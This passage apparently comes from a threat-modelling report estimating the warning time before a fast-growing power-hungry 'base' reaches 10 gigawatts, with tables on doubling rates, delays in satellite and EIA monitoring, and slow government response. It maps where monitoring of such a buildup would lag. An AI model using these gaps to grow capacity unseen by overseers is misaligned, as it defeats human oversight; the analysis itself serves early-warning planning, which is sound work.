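warning time = doubling time × log₂(later size ÷ size when noticed)

Going from 100 megawatts to 10 gigawatts is a hundredfold increase, which takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. That would take 6.6 years at one doubling a year, or about 106 days at one doubling every 16 days, the theoretical rate for Binder's lightweight solar plant.

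| Doubling time | Noticed at 100 MW | Noticed at 1 GW | Noticed at 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 106 days | 53 days | 16 days |
| 4 months | 2.2 years | 13 months | 4 months |
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 2 years |

The four-month row matches the growth of computing at Colossus 2, which added power with bought and rented turbines. That pace is therefore realistic for an open base up to about a gigawatt, though nobody has sustained it to ten gigawatts. The 16-day row is much more speculative because it comes from a paper design that covers only the power supply.

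A 10-gigawatt base would be very hard to overlook, but a useful warning would have to come long before it reached that size. A solar-powered base would need about 60 gigawatts of panels, covering roughly 1,000 square kilometres. By comparison, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds to the grid in 2026. A gas-powered base would burn about 57 million cubic metres of gas a day, twice the capacity of the large Louisiana pipeline.

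Delays in collecting and analysing evidence shorten the warning time. The EIA publishes its yearly survey of power plants in November of the following year, so a plant that opened in January might not appear in it for 22 months, although a monthly update covers many grid-connected plants sooner. Reeves needed eight months to interpret the Urals photograph.

| Delay | Growth if the base doubles yearly | Growth if it doubles every 16 days |
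|---|---|---|
| 3 months between satellite inventories | 19% | About 52 times |
| 8 months, as for the Urals study | 59% | Far past 10 GW |
| 22 months, the longest wait for EIA's yearly survey | 3.6 times | Far past 10 GW |

If a base's power doubled every year, even the slowest of these sources would leave more than four years before a 100-megawatt base reached 10 gigawatts. If it doubled every 16 days, a base that had 100 megawatts just after one quarterly inventory would have about 5 gigawatts by the next and 10 gigawatts about two weeks later.

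Governments also need time to act. At Southaven, the company agreed to remove its temporary turbines about eight months after neighbours first complained about the noise. During that time, the data centre's computing load nearly quadrupled. Officials would probably respond faster to a national security threat than to a pollution dispute. But an eight-month response would come too late for a base that doubled every 16 days, even if observers had noticed it at 100 megawatts.

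Faster monitoring would help only if officials had already decided what evidence would justify an inspection and who would carry it out. A base that doubles every 16 days would grow by about 35 percent between weekly images, so a month of images would be enough to distinguish it from any ordinary construction project.
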